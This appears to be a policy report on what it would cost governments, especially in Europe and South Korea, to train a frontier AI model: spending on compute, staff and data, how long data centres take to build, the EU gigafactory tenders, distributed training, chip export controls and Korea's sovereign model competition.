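If most of the money is spent finding out what works, a country that follows others should be able to spend much less. Ideas spread through papers, gossip and departing staff, and a follower can study a released model's behaviour or train on its outputs. Denain and Wu reasoned that, if so, companies behind the frontier should put a larger share of their computing into final training runs.

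MiniMax fits this prediction, since the share it put into final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which would have helped it. Zhipu doesn't fit, because it was well behind OpenAI in this period but put only 12.3% into final runs. Denain and Wu concluded that three companies are too few to settle whether the prediction holds.

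Even on the favourable reading, MiniMax's share suggests that a follower spends about four times the cost of its final run on computing, compared with about ten times for OpenAI. That would cut a programme's computing bill by more than half, but the bill would still be far above the cost of the final run. A public project that distilled American models on that scale would also be openly breaking the suppliers' terms, while the US government controls its access to chips.

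### What chips, researchers and data cost

Rental prices per unit of computing have barely fallen. Epoch AI used about $2 per H100-hour as a typical price for 2024. Anthropic pays SpaceX an estimated $5.20 an hour for a GB300, which is $2.08 per H100-equivalent. Newer chips are cheaper to buy and run per operation, but demand has so far let their owners keep the savings. In China, Zhipu reported a shortage of computing from February 2026. It raised the price of access to its models by 83% within a few months, and customers still wanted more than it could supply.

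Staff cost less on average than people often assume. MiniMax had 568 employees in June 2026 and paid them $68.9 million over six months, including share awards, or about $240,000 each per year. Zhipu's 1,094 employees cost 1,363 million yuan in 2025, or about $173,000 each, with around 40% of that in shares.

Average pay understates what the most important employees earn. One MiniMax employee who was neither a director nor the chief executive earned about $3.8 million in 2025, nearly all in share options. Top pay in America is much higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were common.

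Salaries are a poor place for a government to save money. A thousand employees at an average of $1 million cost $1 billion a year, which is less than the final run in the worked example. A few experienced engineers who raise utilisation from 20% to 30% would cut the cost of that run by a third.

Training data is the hardest item to price. NueFunnel puts data annotation (paying people to label or write examples) at 6–7% of Zhipu's R&D spending, which would be $13–16 million in the first half of 2025. At MiniMax, about three-quarters of R&D spending went on things other than staff and depreciation. Computing made up 61% of R&D spending in the period Denain and Wu studied, which leaves roughly 15%, or $35 million a year, for data and all other purchases. Neither figure includes the cost of legal disputes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit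 from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so buying them would have been far cheaper. That ruling is American, so a European project can't rely on it.

### How long late starters took

The table lists companies that began without a large language model and later released one near the frontier. A model counts as near the frontier if its developer could point to published benchmarks on which it came close to the leading models at the time, which is a generous standard.

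| Developer | Founded | First language model | First model near the frontier | Time from founding | Money by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 months | about €490 million raised |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 17 months | undisclosed; High-Flyer paid |
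| xAI (US) | March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | about $12 billion raised |
| Moonshot (China) | March 2023 | first Kimi model, October 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 28 months | over $1.3 billion raised |
| MiniMax (China) | December 2021 | abab1, April 2022 | M2, October 2025 | 46 months | $450 million spent on R&D |
| Zhipu (China) | June 2019 | GLM-130B, August 2022 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 73 months | $610 million spent on R&D |

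The dates and sums for the first four companies come from their own announcements and from press reports of their funding rounds. MiniMax's early dates come from the Wikiwand encyclopedia entry *MiniMax Group*. MiniMax and Zhipu are older than the rest, but they are the only two whose accounts show what they had spent. A company may not have spent all the money it raised; xAI, for example, still had a good part of its $12 billion when Grok 3 came out.

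Zhipu's 73 months include more than three years before November 2022, when the launch of ChatGPT made large language models an obvious investment. Counted from that launch, Zhipu took 32 months and MiniMax 35, not much longer than Moonshot.

All these companies except Zhipu had a first model within eight months of their founding. They then spent another one to three and a half years training several more generations, and most of them raised much more money during that time. A national project that unveils a working model after half a year is therefore roughly on schedule, though every company that later dropped out was also on schedule at that stage.

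Mistral is the exception at ten months, but a weaker one than it appears. When Mistral Large came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost a year old and still scored higher on the tests Mistral chose to publish. Two years later, Leicht judged that neither Mistral nor its Canadian counterpart Cohere had ever come close to parity. The frontier was also cheaper to approach in early 2024. Today, €490 million is roughly what MiniMax and Zhipu together spent on R&D in the six months to June.

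Once a developer has a good base model and a practised team, improvements come much faster. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Zhipu reports six versions of its main model in about 11 months. The latest, GLM-5.3, has the same architecture and size as the previous version and differs only in having one more month of post-training. A newcomer that spends two years on its first serious model has to compete with companies that update theirs every couple of months.

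### Why these cases flatter newcomers

The table includes only companies that succeeded. Inflection AI, an American start-up founded in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion and in March 2024 released a model that it described as close to GPT-4. Within weeks, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that investors grouped with Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot among the "six little tigers", gave up training very large models around the start of 2025. Nobody has a full list of such failures, so the success rate is unknown. The median of the six times in the table, about 26 months, covers only successes, so the expected time for a new project is longer.

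Several of the winners also started with advantages beyond the money they raised. High-Flyer was buying chips for its trading business before DeepSeek existed and before American export controls made them hard to get in China. xAI had Elon Musk's fortune and reputation, and could train on posts from X, his social network. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, invested in both Moonshot and MiniMax. A company in this position can begin experiments in its first week, whereas most governments would first have to order chips or negotiate a rental contract.

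Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and from the team at Meta that built the first Llama models. xAI recruited its founding group from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, and Moonshot's founder had done research at Google and Meta. MiniMax's founders came from SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company. These people already knew which experiments were worth running. A company can't acquire that knowledge quickly, whatever its hiring budget, if the people who have it don't want to join.

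DeepSeek is the main evidence to the contrary. It hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities, few of whom had worked at a leading laboratory, and it was still the fastest of the Chinese companies. This offers some encouragement to countries with strong universities. But DeepSeek's engineers also had a large computing cluster to learn on and an owner who didn't need a product, which are both rarer than good graduates.

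Getting close to the frontier has also proved easier than staying there. xAI, the best funded of the six, has become part of SpaceX, which now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google. Leicht takes this as a sign that even rich companies see little commercial value in being second best.

### What a state project would lack

Private developers could decide quickly and change their minds. Zhipu leased much of its computing equipment in 2024, then switched to buying computing as a service, and its capital expenditure fell by 84% in a year. In September 2025, MiniMax had only $1.1 million of property and equipment, while its R&D budget was about $20 million a month. A public body that had to run a tender for each of these decisions would have fallen behind because of procurement delays alone.

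Shares are a harder problem because a ministry or university has none to offer. They made up about 40% of pay at Zhipu in 2025 and nearly all of the income of MiniMax's best-paid researcher. Leicht proposes setting up the project as a private company in which governments hold stakes but officials are kept well away from technical decisions. Leicht also argues against building on existing national champions, because top researchers regard them as having already failed. That seems too harsh for countries where such a company employs most of the people who have trained a large model, but it is a fair guess at how a researcher with an offer from Anthropic would see these companies.

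A state project would also start without customers. Zhipu's and MiniMax's revenue fell far short of their R&D spending in the first half of 2026, when MiniMax took in $117 million and spent $297 million. But Zhipu also trains on long multi-step tasks that it collects from the developers who use its models. A lab without users has to invent or buy such tasks.

Governments can, however, do some things that these companies could not. A government can cover a project's losses for years without a stock-market listing. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026, enough to last a little over two years at its rate of loss in the preceding six months. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot took about that long to get near the frontier. Leicht also points out that a government project with few users in its early years could use nearly all of its computing for research.

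## Records of how long power, sites and chips take

The 10²⁷ FLOP run in the worked example needs about 250,000 H100-equivalents and 310 megawatts (MW) of power to finish in four months. A country can rent a cluster of that size, if one is available, or build one. Large AI data centres have taken from four months to six years to build, and access to electricity explains much of the difference.

### From a site to running chips

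A builder first has to find land near a high-capacity power line and get permission to build there. Developers rarely publish how long this takes, and many leave the work to contractors. Permits can come quickly where officials want the project. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying.

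The grid connection usually takes longest. Connecting a large data centre takes about three years in Scotland and can take five years or more elsewhere in the United Kingdom. A region without spare electricity also needs new power plants and lines. In the United States, a new power plant took an average of five years to connect in 2023. In Texas it takes two to three years, because the grid operator connects plants before it finishes upgrading the lines and reduces their output when the lines are full. In South Korea, a major transmission line to the capital region was due in 2019 and is running eight years late.

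Spending more doesn't always shorten these waits, because the equipment is scarce. In North America, large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local users, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic.

Many builders therefore generate their own power on site, usually with gas, until the grid connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW American data centre takes 18 months to start running this way, compared with 30 months if it waits for the grid. But gas turbines are also in short supply. Large ones take two to three years or more to get, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. On-site power also costs more than grid power and becomes unreliable for sites that need gigawatts.

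Construction can continue while the builder waits for power. Epoch AI, which dates American projects from satellite images and permits, normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and running chips. Workers use that time to install cooling, racks and network cables. Chips and servers make up about 80% of the capital cost but usually arrive near the end, so if power is late, the builder has often not yet paid for most of the project.

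Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow another year after the first chips are running for a 100 MW site to reach full capacity. For larger sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. They estimate time to power, measured until the first chips are running, at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The Emirati government can order its state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Germany has one of Europe's most congested grids.

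These estimates are judgements informed by a few projects in each country, and the researchers have moderate to high confidence only in the one for the United States. For that estimate, they started from 20 sites in Epoch AI's data, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They added five months to both averages because queues have grown and the data may over-represent fast projects.

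The study's timelines start at the announcement or the start of construction, so they leave out the search for land and most of the planning, which can add years. According to the study, the company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW data centre. The appendix, which counts from a later point, gives about three and a half years for what is apparently the same site.

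In the model, delay costs an American site more than any other problem the researchers examined:

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A year's delay costs Phillips-Robins and colleagues' imaginary owner a little over 5% of the site's total value of about $10 billion. Receiving all the income a year later would reduce its value by almost exactly the same share at their discount rate of 6% a year. The result therefore depends on the owner being a large technology company that can borrow cheaply and sell its computing whenever it becomes available.

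A national project would earn little from its chips at first, but would lose much more by waiting. Leading models' training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a cluster that could train a frontier-scale model this year could supply only a fifth of the compute for a leading run next year. A government that wants parity should therefore care even more about speed than the study's figures suggest, and be wary of spending years negotiating cheaper electricity.

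### Memphis and Brussels

xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in 122 days, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. That is less time than Epoch AI normally allows for fitting out a building that already has a roof. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 MW of capacity running six months later, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported. By October 2025 the site had 280,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which is enough for the run in the worked example.

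Few governments could copy xAI, which moved into existing buildings, brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines at Colossus 1 before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the case too unusual to guide other projects. Abilene and New Carlisle are better examples, since both were built on new sites and still opened within a year and a half.

The European Union's gigafactories are the opposite case. These are large AI data centres that private consortia would build with some public money. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them in February 2025. The Good Lobby (2026) counts 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries in the informal round that followed. The EU planned to open the formal call in February 2026 or later, then moved it to May and opened it on July 30.

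Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were due on November 12. The deadline moved to December 3 after no bids had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The call has two lots. The Lot 1 deadline is now February 4, 2027, because governments need more time to approve their national contributions, according to *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys public supercomputers. The Lot 2 deadline is now December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still expects awards in early 2027 and construction to begin that year.

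Winners must have their sites running within 18 months of signing, according to Holland High Tech (2026). If they sign in April 2027 and use all that time, the first gigafactories will open in October 2028.

| Project | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | start of work | running cluster | 4 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | purchase of warehouse | 200 MW running | 6 months |
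| Stargate, Abilene | start of construction | first phase | 13–16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | start of construction | almost 500 MW running | 18 months |
| Typical 100 MW site, US | announcement or construction | first running chips | 24 months |
| Typical 100 MW site, Germany | announcement or construction | first running chips | 42 months |
| EU gigafactories | announcement | required opening | about 44 months |
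| Colt, Mumbai | purchase of land | opening | 72 months |

Abilene has two figures because its first phase had electricity after 13 months and, Epoch AI estimates, was operational after 16 months.

Eighteen months would be faster than a typical American project, so the gigafactory schedule is realistic mainly for bidders that already have a site and a power connection. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, is one of them. Sedlák reports in *Sliby vs. realita* that it is already building a large data centre near Prague that it could expand. Its manager for the gigafactory bid complained that Europe needed action and investment instead of waiting for more papers.

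The money may also fall short. The call is for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, or at least 600,000 in total. If 600,000 GB300s were bought at New Carlisle's cost per H100-equivalent, the seven sites would cost about $75 billion. The programme's target is €30 billion (about $35 billion), of which up to €10 billion would be public. Only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Consortia could buy slower chips, but they would get less computing power.

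Much of the EU's contribution comes late. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* (2026) explains that a large site can get up to €200 million in the first phase and €800 million in the second. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported in June that the field had shrunk from about 70 interested companies to about 10 likely bidders. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, was building its own data centre near Berlin without waiting for subsidies.

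Even a finished gigafactory might not be available for a frontier run. The EU and participating governments will buy computing time for researchers, public authorities and companies of all sizes. To train one leading model, they would have to turn most of those users away for months.

### How much computing Europe has

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. It projects that by 2030 Europe will have about 3.2 million, if all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, and the United States at least 19.4 million.

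Both starting figures are probably too low. The American sites that Epoch AI tracks had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, including 1.4 million at the four largest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario by a group of European researchers and writers, puts Europe's share at roughly 5% of the world's 30 gigawatts. That is 1.5 gigawatts, enough for about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the power consumption of a GB300. RAND's count may leave out smaller and less well documented clusters.

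The ratio of American to European capacity is more reliable than the totals. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put it at eleven to one. Europe 2031's figure implies fifteen to one if the United States still has about three-quarters of world capacity, the share Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for 2025.

The two forecasts differ more about the future. RAND's figures show the American lead over Europe shrinking from eleven times to six times by 2030, but the comparison favors Europe because it sets all likely European projects against a minimum for the United States. Europe 2031 expects Europe's share to rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall to just above 5% in 2031, when the continent would have almost 21 gigawatts. It expects the United States to have a bit less than 70% that year, China around 15% and the rest of the world around 11%.

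Announced projects often open late or never open. SynMax, which sells data on construction, found that developers had claimed over 30 gigawatts of new capacity for 2026, of which about 10 now looks likely. Such shortfalls would affect both sides' forecasts, but Europe's rely more on projects that don't yet exist.

For a training run, the size of the largest site matters more than total capacity. Start Campus in Sines, Portugal, is the only EU site on Epoch AI's list of large data centres. In April 2026 it had 32,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 690,000 at New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects Sines to reach 470,000 in September 2027, a year before the first gigafactories are likely to open. That would be enough for the worked example, but Microsoft is the customer.

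The UAE could get there sooner. Epoch AI expected the country's Stargate site to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents this month and two million at the start of 2028. The Emirati company G42 owns the site, but OpenAI uses it. Sites in the Gulf also face military risk. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain.

A country can therefore host enough computing for a frontier training run and still have none available for its own model. A government could require developers to give a national project priority in exchange for fast permits or a grid connection, but it would have to negotiate this before the developer signs up another customer.

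### Training one model in several places

If no European site is large enough, several smaller ones could train a model together. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and the groups combine their corrections to the model's parameters after every step. A step takes seconds, so the chips need extremely fast connections, which is why developers put them in one place.

DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy for several hundred steps. Site i ends up with slightly different parameters, θᵢ. The sites then exchange only their total changes, and the shared model moves by the average:

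θ_new = θ + η × average of (θᵢ − θ)

Here η controls the size of the move. The actual method also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous moves. All the sites then continue from θ_new. According to AI World, the method matched the quality of standard training with about 500 times less communication and kept working when machines dropped out and rejoined.

Bandwidth between training sites is a solvable problem if the sites exchange data less often. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange sends 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds on a link of one terabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. If the sites exchange every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then send for 16, which wastes 0.3% of their time. GÉANT's *EuroHPC Hyperconnectivity*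 describes a planned network between European supercomputers with links of about one terabit per second.

Distributed training helps most with electricity. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele point out that utilities are more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single multi-gigawatt site, and that the sites can wait in different countries' grid queues at once. Sites that can pause also put less strain on the grid at peak hours. Spreading the sites gives more countries a data centre, which makes it easier for them to agree on a joint project.

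But it adds no chips. Even if they were perfectly pooled and did no other work, RAND's 123,000 H100-equivalents would take almost eight months to do the 10²⁷ FLOP run at 40% utilisation. That is just under the length of the longest run worth doing, but nobody could reserve every large AI cluster in Europe for eight months.

Pooling also has technical drawbacks. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same data, especially with many sites. Slower sites either delay the others or take a smaller share of the work. Google already trains across several data centres, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, but it designs its own chips and runs the sites itself. A coalition of countries would have different chips, operators and laws. AI World considers the hardware easier than the legal questions, because participants would share legal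 responsibility for the model and would need to agree on who is responsible for what.

### The EuroMesh proposal

*Can Europe train a frontier AI model on the compute it owns?* (smashini, 2026) is a short report on EuroMesh, a computer model of how Europe could pool the public machines it already owns. A developer who goes by smashini published both in June 2026. The developer concludes from the model that pooling is better than waiting years for gigawatt sites to get power, and that the public machines could support a frontier-class run around 2028.

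In January 2026, the public inventory from EuroHPC JU (2026) listed 30,324 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI) in operation and another 27,104 on the way. The chips on the way are about as fast as H100s. Many of those in operation are A100s, which are about a third as fast, or AMD chips that are only slightly faster than A100s. Together, all these chips probably have about as much computing power as 40,000 H100s.

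At 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100-equivalents would take two years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The longest run worth doing is 8.6 months, in which they could perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025.

If the public AI supercomputers now on the way raise the pool's capacity fivefold by 2028, to 200,000 H100-equivalents, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months, or 1.8 × 10²⁷ in 8.6 months. EuroMesh's date is therefore plausible for a model trained at roughly the scale of early 2026. But if leading runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by early 2028, fourteen times what the pool could do in 8.6 months. The model would then be "frontier-class" only by the standards of about a year and a half earlier.

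Even that requires every machine to work on one model full time. EuroHPC's supercomputers have served 2,334 projects, including climate simulations. Operators typically stop jobs after one to three days, and for security reasons many of the machines have no direct internet connection. Engineers can work around these limits, but a frontier run would need different rules, and the scientists who now use the machines would have to wait.

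Experience with this kind of training is also limited. INTELLECT-1, one of the better-known examples, had 10 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run in the worked example is about 17,000 times larger. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs* sets out a trial of a 32-billion-parameter model on European public machines. A run across three or four of the newest machines would be a useful next step, because it would reveal most of the practical problems at a fraction of the cost.

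### Dependence on American chips

Whether a country builds one large site or many small ones, it needs chips that American companies design. China can't soon supply enough chips to replace them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it will make only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and Chinese developers want more computing than they can get.

November's licence rule for chip exports to five countries is one of several ways the US government can limit supply. In May 2025 the government rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which had given countries different levels of access depending partly on their security ties with Washington. That removed a limit for many countries, but also a published standard they could plan around. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for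 renting American chips over the internet, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). If it becomes law, renting abroad will offer less protection from export controls than it used to.

CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the gigafactories. The letters may help consortia get chips while relations with the United States are good. But all three companies are American, and the letters don't bind the US government, which controls their exports.

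Owning the chips still offers some protection. Hardware that is already running keeps working after an export ban, whereas a cloud supplier can cut off a customer at once, as Anthropic had to in June. After a ban, the owner could probably finish a training run already under way, but it would have trouble getting replacement chips and would fall behind as others bought newer ones, so it might not be able to do the next run.

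American companies also depend on other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips and their memory. Europe 2031 describes EUV machines as the main limit on how fast AI computing can grow. In its ambitious scenario, Europe uses its position in the supply chain to get more American-made chips and triples its share of world computing to 15% by 2031. Even if Europe decided to do this in 2026, most of the additional capacity would not open until 2030 or 2031.

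RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* judges that Europe has limited leverage in AI, and the speed at which export restrictions take effect supports that view. If the Netherlands stopped selling EUV machines, chip factories would keep using the ones they had and the shortage would build up over years, whereas an American order can stop chip deliveries within days. The machines, which ASML makes, also contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in their export. A threat to withhold the machines would be most useful for negotiating a long-term supply agreement before a project starts, and much less useful once a project's chips are late.

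## National and regional programmes so far

State-backed projects have built working models within months and on modest budgets, but none of these models is near the frontier. South Korea has the fullest record. Its government ran a competition among small teams for a year, concluded that this would not produce a frontier model, and is now starting a second project with about ten times the budget.

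### South Korea's competition

The South Korean government announced its "independent AI foundation model" project in June 2025. It wanted general-purpose models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. The original target was about 95% of the performance of the leading models, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. The government planned to support several teams rather than one company, judge them about every six months, drop the weakest and give the remaining teams more support.

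Fifteen consortia applied to Korea's contest, ten passed a document review, and in August 2025 the government chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). Naver, LG and SK Telecom had all trained language models before ChatGPT came out, so Korea began with more experience than most countries.

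For the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to use, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts, and gave each team about $2 million more to buy its own. Only Upstage accepted the government's offer of about $1.4 million per team to recruit researchers from abroad, an amount well under half of what MiniMax's best-paid researcher earned in 2025.

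The budget for the whole competition is about $350 million, only slightly more than MiniMax spent on R&D in the first half of 2026.

SK Telecom built its first entry, A.X K1, in one round. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the model as having 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and a training corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. SK Telecom supplied the chips itself, starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200s and ending with 1,536. The whole project took about four months, including about 73 days of pre-training.

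Assuming one pass through the corpus, pre-training took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the worked example. Renting the chips for 73 days at $2–3 an hour each would have cost $4–8 million. The successor, A.X K2, took slightly less, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. SK Telecom was gaining practice with each round but not approaching frontier training scale.

### Naver's disqualification and the August results

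Benchmarks made up 40% of the score in the first round, expert reviews 35% and user tests 25%. NC AI came last and was due to be the only team eliminated. But the government also disqualified Naver, because its model used vision and audio encoders from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a separate, usually much smaller network that turns images or sound into a form the language model can process.

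The government decided what the teams could take from open models only after they had submitted their work. The teams could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves from scratch. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the government would not reinstate the company.

The strict rule is defensible, since engineers learn little about building a component by downloading it. But the programme lost one of its most experienced teams in a dispute over a component that Naver said it could replace. A government planning a similar contest could avoid this by publishing the rule before anyone starts training.

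To fill the gap, the government held an extra contest and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up that had split off from the software company Moreh in February 2025. The four teams released their new models in July 2026. On August 18, the government announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had been eliminated.

Kan and colleagues call the eliminated model the best open one from outside China. If they are right, the tournament dropped its strongest model. Scoring like the first round's can easily produce that result, because experts and users accounted for 60% of the marks and a team could lead on benchmarks and still lose. The ranking also compared the teams only with each other, so it does not measure how far the survivors were from the frontier.

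The competition had cost about 200 billion won ($150 million) by late September, according to 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). It gave Korea several openly available models and a group of engineers who had trained more than one generation of them.

### Why the government started a second project

Under the original plan, the two finalists would each have received 1,000 chips for the whole of 2027. On October 2, 2026, the second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that support on this scale could not keep up with frontier models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether competing teams could close the gap if each got more chips, and they agreed that Korea would have to concentrate its resources instead.

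Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that Anthropic's preview of Mythos in April convinced both the government and the companies that the race had entered a different phase. Ryu admitted that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated, though he thought this was unavoidable when resources were so limited.

The competition will continue, with two finalists due to be chosen in February 2027. A separate frontier project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, is due to start in March. The finalists can join it or adapt their existing models for particular industries. Jie (2026) explains in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* that the finalists are not guaranteed the new money, because other companies can apply too.

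The South Korean government will invest in return for shares, so that the public gets part of any profit, and participating companies must match its investment. One option, close to Leicht's proposal, is a new company that would bring together the country's leading developers. It could pay researchers partly in shares. But the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the investment, a step that a private investor would not face.

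김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipient around February, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. If the ministry keeps to this schedule, a project large enough to attempt a frontier-scale run will start 21 months after the competition was announced.

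### An unclear target

Ryu called it unrealistic to aim to compete equally with the richest American companies. He thinks about 5 trillion won from the state, with as much again from private investors, could produce a model close to China's best open ones. The budget's goal is more ambitious: a model at the very top level worldwide.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave cybersecurity threats as one reason for the new project, but the lower target is poorly suited to that purpose. Kimi K3 fell far short of the best American models in the government cyber tests in July. A Korean model at Kimi K3's level would be useful for many purposes, but it would be well behind Mythos in cybersecurity, where Mythos had caused the most alarm.

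Some Korean experts doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little use for the other models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the first project also aimed at the frontier when it began. Choi wants the government to state what the second project should achieve and by when, and to avoid paying twice for the same data.

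Others worry about demand. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants public bodies to buy Korean AI services instead of building their own chatbots, so that Korean companies get their first customers. This would also give the developers real user tasks to train on. Ko also wants the government to set aside some of its chips for small companies and universities. That is harder to combine with a frontier training run, because the ministry had just decided to stop spreading chips among many users.

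### What 3.85 trillion won buys

Most of the frontier project's money is for hardware. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) lists 3.85 trillion won for about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, 800 billion won for data and 25 billion won for talent. These add up to 4.675 trillion won, which explains why some reports give 4.6 trillion and others 4.7 trillion.

The hardware budget works out at about 380 million won ($284,000) per chip, far above the price of the chip itself. Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' keeps getting more expensive* (2026) uses a ministry document to explain part of the difference. The government plans to buy 140 complete racks at 27.5 billion won ($20 million) each. Each rack includes 72 Rubin chips (10,080 in total), 36 ordinary processors, the switches that connect them, network cards and liquid cooling.

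But even a complete rack should cost much less than that. In June, the investment bank Bernstein estimated the price at $9.1 million, and Morgan Stanley at about $7.8 million. The government said it had allowed for further price rises and for infrastructure. An Nvidia representative quoted in Money Today's *Next-generation chip 'Rubin' grows increasingly expensive* (2026) said a full installation also includes networking, cooling and data storage.

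Nvidia had recently warned customers of a price rise of around 15%. Adding that brings Bernstein's estimate to about 14 billion won per rack, or half of what the government has budgeted. The other half, about 1.9 trillion won for all 140 racks, would have to cover infrastructure and any further price increases.

For comparison, in another Korean project, the ministry chose three cloud companies in June to install 9,704 chips for 2.08 trillion won, according to Digital Today. In a separate one, a consortium led by Samsung SDS will build the National AI Computing Center, which is to have 15,000 AI chips and cost 2.5 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*.

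| Project | Budget | Chips | Budget per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier project | 3.85 trillion won | 10,080 Rubin | 382 million won |
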